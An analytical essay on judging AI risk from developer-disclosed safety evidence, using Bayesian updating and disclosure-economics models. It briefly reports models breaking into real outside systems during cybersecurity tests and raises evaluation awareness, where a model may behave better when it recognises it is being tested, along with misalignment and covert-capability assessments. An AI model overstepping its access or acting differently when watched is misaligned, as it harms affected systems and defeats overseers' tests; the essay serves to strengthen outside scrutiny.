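# Judging AI risk from evidence the developer chose to disclose

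## What can an outsider see of a developer's safety evidence?

Most public evidence about the safety of advanced AI models comes from the companies that build them. A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and publishes an account of what it found. Below, "safety report" means any document in which a developer describes the risks of its own models. Much of the evidence in these reports comes from self-reported evaluations, which are tests that the developer ran, scored and published itself. Regulators, customers, journalists and the public have to judge from this account how dangerous the model is, without access to the logs or to unreported results. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a "massive information asymmetry" makes it hard for scientists outside the companies to take part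 in debates about safety standards.

### The documents

A system card accompanies a model's release. Anthropic's newest dates from November 2026, when the company launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), works through the card's chapters, which cover subjects including biological threats, cyberattack skills, influence campaigns and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read). Cards can follow each other quickly, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, 5.1, is dated 1 September, ten weeks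 earlier.

A developer's periodic risk report covers its models together, including any it never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and describes the company's position as of 15 July. Much of it is a chain of numbered claims. The first claim in the chapter on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several later claims depend on this one, because if models cannot misbehave in secret, a lack of observed misbehaviour is reassuring. The report also disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", which Anthropic's staff "heavily used", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Someone who followed only product launches would not have known it existed.

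The third kind of document is the outside review, in which a person or organization not employed by the developer examines its models, data or arguments. The most active outside reviewer at present is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

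Reviewers sometimes get less. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their terms let the company veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. Still, an agreement with the company under review determines what an outside reviewer sees and how much of that the public sees.

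### Six points of selection

Publishing safety evidence about a model involves deciding which hazards to consider, which tests to run and how much effort to put into them, which runs to count, how to summarise the results, what to redact, and when to publish. The developer makes most of these decisions.

Anthropic's August report addresses three hazards: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not address mass unemployment, so the company's low risk ratings don't cover that. The developer also decides how bad a hazard must get before it counts. In the report, Anthropic listed changes to its own safety policy since the previous edition, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

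Safety tests can miss the behaviour they are meant to detect. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, it disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to catch a model acting against its developer's wishes. METR thought that evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested, and perhaps behaving better as a result) might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

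In the summer of 2026, the number of security incidents the public heard about depended on which test transcripts Anthropic had searched. On 30 July the company disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic later reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across the missing set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. Before that, readers could not tell what the 141,000 transcripts included. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained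 in a letter to the company that it had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the scan covered.

Summaries lose information even when nobody intends it. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed staff on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR (2026) found that the company's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the sample size, and one answer matters more when there are few of them.

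To redact a document is to remove passages or figures from its public version. In its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it redacts text that would make misuse easier, or that would expose commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the ground that it could speed up other AI developers. Readers know this because METR had kept the right to issue a redaction statement, a public note on whether the company removed material and whether the reviewer's conclusions depended on it.

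Outsiders may also learn of problems late, because Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on a large body of contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number at 133 million. Anthropic described the lapse in its August 2026 report, four months after it had ended.

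A developer makes some of these choices before it has any results. If it picks an easy test, the evidence is weak, but a reader who knows the test can discount the result. Choices made after the results are in are harder to judge, because the developer's decisions about which runs to count, how to word the summary, what to cut and how long to wait can depend on what the results were. Outsiders usually can't see the selection rule, meaning the rule by which a developer decides which evidence to publish. The developer may have good reasons for withholding something, such as keeping a recipe for a pathogen out of a public document or protecting its training methods from competitors, but the reader still doesn't know what was withheld.

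### Lying, cheap talk, withholding and not knowing

A safety report can mislead in several ways, and a reader should respond differently to each.

Lying is saying something one knows is false, such as a developer reporting that its model passed a test it failed. Cheap talk, a term from economics, covers statements that take no effort to make and that nobody can check, such as a company's assurance that it takes safety very seriously. Cheap talk may be true, but a careless company can say the same words as easily as a careful one. Cotra thinks many of the industry's claims about losing control of AI have a similar defect because they are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove.

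Selective disclosure means publishing some true evidence while choosing to keep back other evidence, so it can mislead readers even when every published sentence is true. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the point at which the company expected self-improving AI might start to become a concern. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, and SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic as publicly admitting to less confidence in this judgment, so the company had not hidden its doubts altogether. Even so, most readers would get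 quite a different picture from the public sentence than from the private version.

An outsider may be unable to tell whether a developer withheld an incident or didn't know about it. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins but not a fourth, which it was unaware of at the time. To a reader, its announcement would have looked the same as one from a company that had deliberately left out an incident.

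Withholding evidence is the main problem, largely regardless of how honest a particular company is. Lying about a test result is risky because the logs exist, employees have seen them, and outside reviewers now sometimes read the unredacted file. METR read the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought the evidence in it was generally represented clearly, though it found several of the arguments weak. That is one document from one company, so it does not rule out lying elsewhere. Unverifiable claims do limited harm to readers who have learned to ignore them, but selective disclosure is harder to guard against. Companies practise it openly, often for defensible reasons, and a fact-checker could check every line of a selective report without finding an error.

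Economists use the term verifiable disclosure for a setting in which the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Under certain conditions, their theory predicts unravelling, in which readers treat silence as the worst news and nearly every sender therefore discloses. One condition is that readers know the sender has the evidence. Unravelling can fail if they don't, because silence might then reflect innocent ignorance. Treating published results as genuine is a working assumption. Cotra makes a similar one about outside evaluators: other scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not outright lying, but should not have to trust their judgment calls.

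### How much a result should change a reader's mind

Suppose, then, that a published result is genuine. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the weight of evidence by how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. An observation that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's view of which is true.

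If a dangerous model passes a test 20% of the time and a safe model passes it 90% of the time (invented figures), a pass is 90/20, or 4.5, times as probable from a safe model. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that the model was dangerous started with even odds and should now hold odds of 4.5 to 1 that it is safe. That lowers the probability of danger to 1/5.5, or about 18%. A reader who started at 10% would end near 2.4%. The evidence has the same weight for both readers, but they still disagree because they started with different beliefs. A failure would be stronger evidence. A dangerous model fails 80% of the time and a safe one 10%, so a failure favours "dangerous" by 8 to 1 and would raise the first reader's estimate from 50% to 89%.

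The strength of this evidence depends on those two pass rates, and the one for dangerous models is especially hard to know. METR's worry about evaluation awareness is in effect a worry about this rate. If a dangerous model can often tell that it is being tested and behaves well, it might pass 70% of the time instead of 20%. The ratio then drops to about 1.3, and a pass lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 44%. METR also thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, which amounts to a ratio not far from 1. It nonetheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

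So far the calculation has treated the reader as someone who watched the test take place. A reader of a safety report is in a different position. What this reader observes is that *the developer published a pass*, and for that to happen the model had to pass and the developer had to decide to publish. The likelihood ratio has to cover both steps:

(0.9 × chance that the developer publishes a safe model's pass) ÷ (0.2 × chance that it publishes a dangerous model's pass)

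If the two chances of publication are equal, they cancel and the ratio is still 4.5. A published pass therefore keeps its full weight as evidence even if the developer ran the test only once and would have withheld a failure. That policy changes only how a reader should interpret the absence of a published result.

Developers of safe and dangerous models may well differ, though, in how often they publish a pass. If developers of safe models have plenty of good results and publish this one only half the time, while developers of dangerous models have few and publish every pass, the ratio becomes 0.45 ÷ 0.2, or 2.25, and the reader's belief in danger falls from 50% to only 31%. If instead developers of dangerous models have seen other troubling signs and hold back half of their passes for fear of looking foolish later, while developers of safe models publish all of theirs, the ratio rises to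 9 and the belief in danger falls to 10%. The test and its result are the same in both cases. A developer that could rerun the test until the model passed, and then publish only the pass, would push the ratio down towards 1.

Outsiders can't estimate these publication chances with confidence, but they sometimes learn about the selection rule, for example from redaction statements. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. In its November assessment of Anthropic, it said that most of the best evidence was missing. Readers can therefore check the reasoning in the *Frontier Risk Report* against most of the evidence behind it, but they have to rely much more on METR's judgment for the November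 findings.

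## What does an omission say about the evidence left out?

A reader can weigh a missing result as evidence, just as they would a published one. The likelihood ratio for an omission is the rate at which developers omit bad results divided by the rate at which they omit good ones. If developers omit every bad result and a quarter of the good ones, an omission is four times as likely when the result is bad. If they omit both at the same rate, an omission is not evidence about whether the result was good or bad.

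Outsiders can't count these omissions because they don't see what the developer withheld. Economists have instead worked out how often omissions occur by asking what a sender who wants to look good would withhold from readers who know that motive. The simplest version of the theory leads to the extreme conclusion that withholding never benefits the sender. Later versions show when that conclusion fails, and by how much.

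### Unravelling

Suppose AI models come in four safety grades, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, with a quarter of all models in each. Every developer knows its model's grade and can prove it at no cost. It can withhold the grade but cannot claim a false one. It wants readers to rate its model as highly as possible.

If all developers kept quiet, readers would put every model at the average, 2.5. Developers whose models score 4 or 3 would do better by publishing. Once they publish, only the developers with a 2 or a 1 are still silent, so readers who think it through lower their estimate for those models to 1.5. Now the developers with a 2 gain by publishing. That leaves only the 1s, so readers treat silence as a 1, and developers with a 1 no longer gain anything by keeping quiet.

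With finer grades, the argument only takes more steps. Smith's notes for Stanford students, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, use grade averages spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 disclose, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 also wants to disclose. The average among those still silent then falls to 2.45, and each further round halves its distance from 2.0.

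These rounds don't actually have to take place, since readers and senders can both see where they lead. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, proved the result by contradiction. If sellers of two different qualities both stayed silent, buyers would pay a price between what the two products are worth. The seller of the better product would then earn more by revealing its quality, so it would not stay silent. Grossman's seller was a monopolist dealing with customers who had never bought from it before and never would again, which is where the temptation to mislead is greatest. The result holds even there because customers only need to reason about the seller's motives.

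The argument applies to vague statements as well as silence. In Grossman's example, a seller offers a box that can hold up to 100 apples and says it contains at least six. A buyer should conclude it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume that quality is "the poorest possible consistent with his disclosure". Anthropic's public statement that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2 had the same form. A reader who applied Grossman's rule would have placed the figure just below 2, in line with the company's private estimate.

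Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with what he called a persuasion game. A salesman with several pieces of data about a product can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer then decides how much to buy. Milgrom required the buyer to act sensibly on whatever report arrives, which rules out an outcome where the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore never says anything useful. In every remaining outcome, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase, because the buyer responds to any gap with "extreme skepticism".

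### What the argument assumes

If unravelling worked perfectly for AI, every developer would publish all its safety evidence, and any gap in a report would imply that the missing evidence was unfavourable. Unravelling works only if the developer has the evidence, readers know that it does, publishing itself has no downside, readers can check what is published, and readers are sceptical enough to assume the worst about whatever is withheld.

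The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his game can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A reader of a safety report can sometimes check a published figure by running the same test on the released model, but has no comparable way to check that the developer ran no other tests.

Checking evidence can also take too much effort to be useful. Grossman's example is a doctor whose research on ulcers would take a patient years of medical training to follow. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can verify that. Safety evidence often comes in the same two forms, as thousands of pages of test logs that only specialists can interpret or as a one-line assurance that nobody can verify.

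Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argued in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a reader can get the whole truth from a single party with a stake in the decision if the reader understands the relevant variables and that party's strategy and preferences. A reader without this knowledge generally cannot make up for it by listening to several interested parties, although doing so can help if their interests are sharply opposed.

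A developer's preferences are usually clear, since it wants its models to look safe, but they are less clear for dangerous abilities. A high score on a hacking test makes a model look risky to a regulator and impressive to a customer. If the developer cares more about the customer, a missing score is more likely to be a low one, and a reader who assumes the most dangerous result will probably overestimate the model's abilities. Models of disclosure also assume that the sender cares only about the impression it makes now. Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits.

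Competition between senders does not reliably protect readers from selective disclosure. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each sender may disclose less because others are disclosing, and an extra sender can leave the reader worse off. In AI, rivals and critics also rarely have access to the developer's internal tests, so those with the strongest interest in contradicting a safety report often lack the evidence to do so.

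Limits on readers' attention weaken unravelling too. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer infers that everything missing is no better than the worst item reported. Suppose a developer runs ten similar tests, scored from 0 to 1 with every score equally likely, and publishes the best three. If the lowest published score is 0.8, the other seven lie between 0 and 0.8, and a reader can expect them to average 0.4. That is a much milder conclusion than assuming all seven scored zero, but it depends on the reader knowing that there were ten tests.

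### When the developer may have no evidence

Companies disclose less than unravelling predicts, and in the 1980s accounting researchers tried to explain why. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) took the hardest case to explain, in which a manager withholds information that wouldn't help a competitor, such as a forecast of annual earnings. Dye argued that managers can do this because investors can't be sure they have the information. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the model.

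To apply the model to a safety test, let *x* be how safe the test shows an AI system to be, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, so that a reader with no information expects 1/2. With probability *q*, the developer has no result and cannot prove that it has none. A developer with a result publishes it if *x* is above a cut-off *T*, which is the value readers assume when a developer publishes nothing.

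Silence then comes from two groups. Developers with no result make up a share *q* of the total, and their models average 1/2. Developers with a result below *T* make up a share (1 − *q*)*T*, and their models average *T*/2. A reader who can't tell the groups apart takes the weighted average:

estimate after silence = [*q* × 1/2 + (1 − *q*)*T* × *T*/2] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)*T*]

A developer whose result is exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, so this estimate has to equal *T*. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives *q*(1 − *T*)² = *T*², and taking square roots gives

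*T* = √*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*)

*T* is therefore both the worst result a developer will publish and the reader's estimate when a developer publishes nothing. If a quarter of developers have no result (*q* = 0.25), *T* is 1/3. If only 4% have none, *T* is 1/6. As *q* approaches zero, so does *T*, and the outcome approaches full unravelling.

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer more directly. A developer is always silent if its result is, or would have been, below the cut-off, but if the result is, or would have been, above it, the developer is silent only if it never obtained one, which has probability *q*. The likelihood ratio of silence, in favour of a result below the cut-off, is therefore 1/*q*, or 4 in the first case and 25 in the second. In the first case, silence raises the chance that the true value lies in the bottom third from 1/3 to 2/3. For a reader who worries mainly about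 very unsafe models, that rise matters more than the fall in the average from 1/2 to 1/3.

The algebra also gives the share of silent developers who have nothing to publish, rather than evidence they are withholding. That share falls as *q* falls. With *q* at 0.25, half of all developers are silent, and half of the silent ones have nothing to publish. With *q* at 0.04, a fifth are silent, and only a fifth of those have nothing to publish.

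Readers who reason like this mark silent developers down by the right amount on average, but they still misjudge individual cases. At *q* = 0.25, the developers that are hiding something have models averaging 1/6, while the honest developers with no result have models averaging 1/2. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they credit both with 1/3, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Anthropic was in the second group in July 2026 with respect to the fourth break-in, which it had not yet found.

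Smith also concludes from the general model that the cut-off is always below the average, so a developer with an above-average result publishes it. Smith's other conclusion is that, for a given *q*, withholding results below this cut-off gives readers the lowest possible estimate after silence. A reader who knows *q* can therefore work out a minimum for the average among silent developers' models. At *q* = 0.25, that average is at least 1/3 however developers choose what to withhold, provided that the developers with no result really are average.

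That proviso can fail, because a developer can choose not to run a test. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), Milgrom's later survey of the field, treats the amount of testing as the seller's decision, and the seller may test too little or too much when testing costs money. A company whose staff have seen worrying signs in everyday use may prefer not to measure them, so "We did not test for this" may be true and still be bad news. If developers without a result have models averaging 0.3 instead of 0.5, and everything else stays the same, the reader's estimate after silence falls from 0.33 to 0.22 at *q* = 0.25.

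### When publishing has a cost

Sometimes readers know that evidence exists because they can see that it was redacted. Smith suggests that uncertainty about whether a company has information cannot explain such cases, and that a cost of disclosure probably does. One example is companies that redact contracts in their filings with the US securities regulator. With drug trials, by contrast, outsiders often can't tell whether the results are in yet. Safety reports can have both kinds of omission. A model with disclosure costs fits a redacted passage, while Dye's model is the first to try for a test that the report never mentions.

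The standard model with costs is Verrecchia's, from 1983. The developer certainly has a result, but publishing it costs *c*, measured on the same scale as safety. A cost of 0.1 means that publication hurts the developer as much as a drop of 0.1 in readers' opinion of its model. The developer publishes only if *x* − *c* is better than the estimate readers would form from silence. With *x* uniform between 0 and 1, the withheld results run from 0 to *T* and average *T*/2, so at the cut-off

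*T* − *c* = *T*/2, and therefore *T* = 2*c*

In Verrecchia's model, if publication costs *c* and *c* is below 0.5, developers withhold results below 2*c*, and the average quality of what they withhold is *c*. At a cost of 0.1, they withhold results below 0.2, and readers should estimate the quality of a silent developer's AI system at 0.1. At a cost of 0.3, they withhold everything below 0.6, including some results that are better than average, and the estimate after silence is 0.3. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes, and the reader's estimate stays at 1/2. A withheld result can therefore be better than average but too expensive to publish, whereas in Dye's model it is always worse than average.

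The two main reasons AI developers give for redactions are that disclosure could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Both are costs in this sense, but revealing a trade secret hurts the developer, while helping an attacker would mostly hurt the public. The developer weighs harm to the public only as far as it cares about the public or expects to be blamed.

Both reasons are often good, but they excuse less than they seem to, because a developer can usually publish a grade without the details. Reporting that a model failed a test of help with biological weapons reveals little about how to build one, whereas the transcript might reveal a lot. If a report gives the grade but withholds the transcript, the reader can't check the grade but should not assume the worst about it. If the grade is missing too, the hazard explains only part of the omission, and the reader should estimate *c* for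 publishing the grade alone.

The cost of disclosure may also depend on the result. Smith mentions that Verrecchia's model is commonly criticized for treating this cost as fixed. A test transcript is fairly safe to publish if the AI model gave an attacker no useful help, but not if it helped a great deal. If only bad results are dangerous to publish, a developer that withholds a result on safety grounds has told readers roughly what it was. Redactions to protect trade secrets can be similarly revealing. Evidence that AI greatly speeds up a company's research is worth more to rivals than evidence that it barely helps, so a redaction on commercial grounds suggests a large effect. This is weak evidence, because rivals can also learn from methods that failed.

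What an omission implies also depends on how informative the test is. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a later finding of Verrecchia's that the more precise the information, the lower the cut-off for disclosing it, because withholding precise information does a company more damage. In the uniform example with a cost of 0.1, suppose a published result moves readers only half as far from their starting point of 1/2 as a perfect test would. Developers then withhold results below 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the estimate after silence is 0.35 instead of 0.1. Readers judge the omission of a crude test less harshly because even a good result would not have raised their estimate much.

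A sound reason for withholding a result may not stay sound, because the cost of disclosure can fall over time. A trade secret loses its value once rivals have caught up, and a description of a security hole is harmless once the developer has fixed the hole. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the paper, that the cut-off then falls too, which may help to explain why companies delay some of their accounting figures. If the cost drops from 0.2 to 0.05, the cut-off drops from 0.4 to 0.1, and a developer that withheld a result of 0.3 should now publish it. If it stays silent, the reader should lower their estimate from 0.2 to 0.05.

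### Routine tests and unusual ones

The two models can be combined, since a developer may lack a result and may also face a cost for disclosing one it has. The table gives solutions to the uniform case for four kinds of test. The values of *q* and *c* are invented, but their order is realistic.

| Kind of test | Chance that the developer has no result (*q*) | Cost of publishing (*c*) | Developer publishes results above | Reader's estimate after silence |
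|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and harmless to publish | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Routine but hazardous to publish | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Novel and harmless to publish | 0.5 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Novel and hazardous to publish | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Before looking at the report, the reader expected 0.5 in every row. An omission lowers that expectation by two thirds in the first row but by only about a seventh in the last. Nearly every developer runs the standard tests, which take an afternoon and produce a score that fits in one line, so there is hardly any innocent reason for leaving one out. But many developers will not have run a new test that needs months of work by specialists, and those that have may not know how to interpret the score, which makes it less precise and raises the cut-off further.

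In the table, the chance that the company has no result softens the verdict more than the harm from disclosing one. The estimate rises by 0.08 when a routine test becomes harmful to disclose, and by 0.24 when a test that is harmless to disclose is novel rather than routine. A company that wants readers to forgive an omission therefore gains more from being believed when it says it has no result than when it says the result is secret. This creates an uncomfortable incentive not to run the test, since that is the surest way to have no result.

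Whether a test is routine depends on the developer as well as the test. If a company reported a test for three models in a row but not for the fourth, it probably still has the equipment and staff to run it, so *q* is low even if no other company runs the test. *q* is also low if the company has publicly said that it runs the test on every model. A higher *q* is reasonable for a small developer that has never reported the test. Readers can also revise *q* when they learn how much testing the company did overall.

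### Questions that readers do not know to ask

Scepticism doesn't help a reader who has never heard of a hazard. They won't notice that a safety report fails to mention it, so the omission won't count against the developer. Milgrom and Roberts exclude this case by assuming that the reader is well informed about the relevant variables. That assumption is probably the one that fails most often for AI, because the developer may be the first to discover that a kind of misbehaviour exists.

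Suppose a share *a* of readers know about the question and reason as in the unravelling argument, while the rest stay at 1/2 unless the developer publishes something. The developer certainly has a result, publishing is free, and it cares about the average opinion. Silence earns it *T*/2 from the informed readers and 1/2 from the others, so the cut-off solves

*T* = *a* × *T*/2 + (1 − *a*) × 1/2, which gives *T* = (1 − *a*) ÷ (2 − *a*)

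The developer withholds every result below 1/2 if no readers know about the question, below 1/3 if half of them know, and below 1/11 if 90% know.

The first of these cut-offs is the same as in Dye's model at *q* = 0.25, but in Dye's model all readers arrive at an estimate that is right on average. Here the models whose developers stay silent average 1/6. Informed readers estimate this correctly, while the others still believe 1/2. More scepticism would not help the others, because they don't know there is a question to be sceptical about unless somebody tells them. Until Anthropic disclosed its unreleased Model 2, no outsider could have complained that test results for it were missing.

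Lowering every safety estimate a little to allow for unknown hazards is a poor way to handle gaps in the evidence, because it penalises a developer that has tested for everything it can think of as much as one that has hidden a hazard it found.

### Innocent and guilty reasons for silence

The reasons why a result may be missing fall into rough groups according to what the developer did.

A developer is innocent if it never thought of the test or lacked the time or skill to run it, which is the case *q* describes. A developer that skipped the test because it feared the result is guilty, but outsiders can't tell the two apart. A developer that has a result has an innocent reason to withhold it if publishing would help attackers or competitors, as long as that reason applies to everything it withheld. It is guilty if it uses secrecy as a pretext, hides a bad number, or relies on readers not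 knowing what to ask. A developer that shortens a long report by cutting its weakest results is in between, since it had to cut something but chose the results that looked worst.

The reason for an omission matters for deciding whom to blame, but it matters less than people tend to assume for estimating how safe a model is. That estimate depends on how often bad results are left out compared with good ones, and an innocent reason can skew that ratio as much as a guilty one. For example, a company that withholds dangerous transcripts to protect the public will leave out a larger share of the bad results than of the good ones, and readers should account for that without thinking worse of the company.

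One objection to this approach is that it overestimates how deliberately developers choose what to leave out. Developers write safety reports under deadline pressure, with several teams sending in results up to the last day, and people forget a table or lose track of a run. On this view, most omissions are accidents, and a reader who treats them as strategy mistakes disorganization for intent.

The objection is partly right, and the model can account for it. Smith notes that the group with "no information" can also include managers who do not care about the share price or who cannot credibly convey what they know. An employee who forgets a table belongs there too, since the omission has nothing to do with what the table showed. In the routine test with *q* = 0.04, suppose that developers also mislay 22% of their results, good and bad alike. A good result now goes missing about 25% of the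 time instead of 4%. The likelihood ratio of an omission falls from 25 to about 4, and the reader's estimate after silence rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Muddle on that scale makes an omission much weaker evidence, but the omission is still informative because some developers withhold results deliberately. Once readers expect muddle, those developers can safely withhold anything below 1/3, whereas before they had to publish everything above 1/6.

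An omission is at least weak evidence of a bad result unless the reader is sure that the developer never withholds results on purpose. Suppose a careless developer loses a quarter of its results, good or bad, and a calculating one loses the same quarter and also suppresses every bad result. A reader who thinks the two equally likely should expect a bad result to go missing 62.5% of the time and a good one 25% of the time, which makes a bad result 2.5 times as likely to be missing.

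Results left out through haste may also be worse than average. A good result can go straight into the report, but a bad one leads somebody to suspect a bug and rerun the test, and the report is out by the time the second result arrives. If developers lose 30% of below-average results this way and 10% of above-average ones, the lost results average 0.375 instead of 0.5, even though nobody meant to hide anything. If a company loses track of its own safety tests, readers also have a separate reason to doubt its other safety work.

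If a developer omits results through carelessness, flattering ones should go missing about as often as embarrassing ones. Readers can check this when omitted results come to light later. Suppose ten do, and nine of them are unfavourable. If half of all the developer's results are unfavourable and it loses them at random, nine or more out of ten would be unfavourable only about 1% of the time. But before concluding that the developer hid them, a reader should ask how the ten came to light. Journalists and former employees have their own reasons for passing on unfavourable results, and less reason to leak favourable ones.

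## How much is a favourable result worth when the developer chose it?

A published pass is weaker evidence if the developer could rerun the test until the model passed, because even a dangerous model will eventually pass by chance. A developer can also choose which data to show, which test to run, and whether to test at all.

### Trying until the model passes

In the earlier example, where a dangerous model passes 20% of the time and a safe one 90%, a pass on a single, honestly reported test had a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and lowered a reader's belief in danger from 50% to 18%. Now suppose the developer may try up to five times and publish one pass without mentioning any failures. A dangerous model fails all five attempts with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it passes at least once about 67% of the time. A safe model almost always does. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 ÷ 0.67,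 or 1.5, and a reader who knows the developer had up to five attempts should lower their belief in danger only from 50% to 40%.

| Attempts allowed | Dangerous model gets at least one pass | Safe model gets at least one pass | Likelihood ratio of a published pass | Belief in danger (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 2.75 | 27% |
| 5 | 67% | over 99.9% | 1.5 | 40% |
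| 10 | 89% | over 99.9% | 1.1 | 47% |

If the developer had also disclosed the failures, the reader would often have reached the opposite conclusion. A dangerous model has an 8.2% chance of failing four times and then passing, while a safe model has a 0.009% chance, so the dangerous model is about 900 times as likely to produce that record. Even one failure followed by a pass is 1.8 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

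Readers seldom know how many attempts the developer made. A reader who thinks it equally likely that the developer allowed itself one attempt or five should give a published pass a ratio of about 2.2, which leaves the probability of danger at 31%.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that once we know whether a model is dangerous, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next. Real attempts are usually correlated. If a test always gives the same model the same result, a model that fails once will fail all five times, so reruns don't weaken the evidence and the ratio stays at 4.5. Rewording the prompts, changing the grader or switching to a slightly different version of the model makes the attempts more independent, which gives a dangerous model more chances to pass. For five attempts, the true ratio will normally be between 1.5 and 4.5.

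A team that reruns only the failures, because it suspects bugs, is following the same procedure without meaning to mislead anyone.

### A measured case: Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few companies could privately enter several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and publish only the score they preferred. Visitors to the site type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical formula turns the votes into scores. The researchers used records of about two million of these contests. In the first three months of 2025, Google had 10 private versions on the site and Meta had 27, shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

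The researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model to the leaderboard to see how much an extra entry helps. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone can explain the difference. A company free to publish only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

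If the margins are 95% intervals, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 10 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so choosing the best would also have selected for some real quality. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they showed that Meta had the opportunity to inflate its score but not how much it gained. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking and had questioned the organisers about how often its models appeared.

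Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, not safety, but any safety test with a noisy score and unlimited private attempts would have the same problem. The researchers also point out that nothing guarantees the version on the leaderboard is the one the company sells. For safety, that could matter more than a few points of score inflation, since a pass by one version is weak evidence about another.

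### Choosing which data to show

A developer with thousands of test results can, without relying on luck, leave out unflattering ones until the rest look like those of a better model. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, Gao (2023) worked out how far this can go when the sender of the data can remove observations but not invent them, and the reader does not know how many there were originally.

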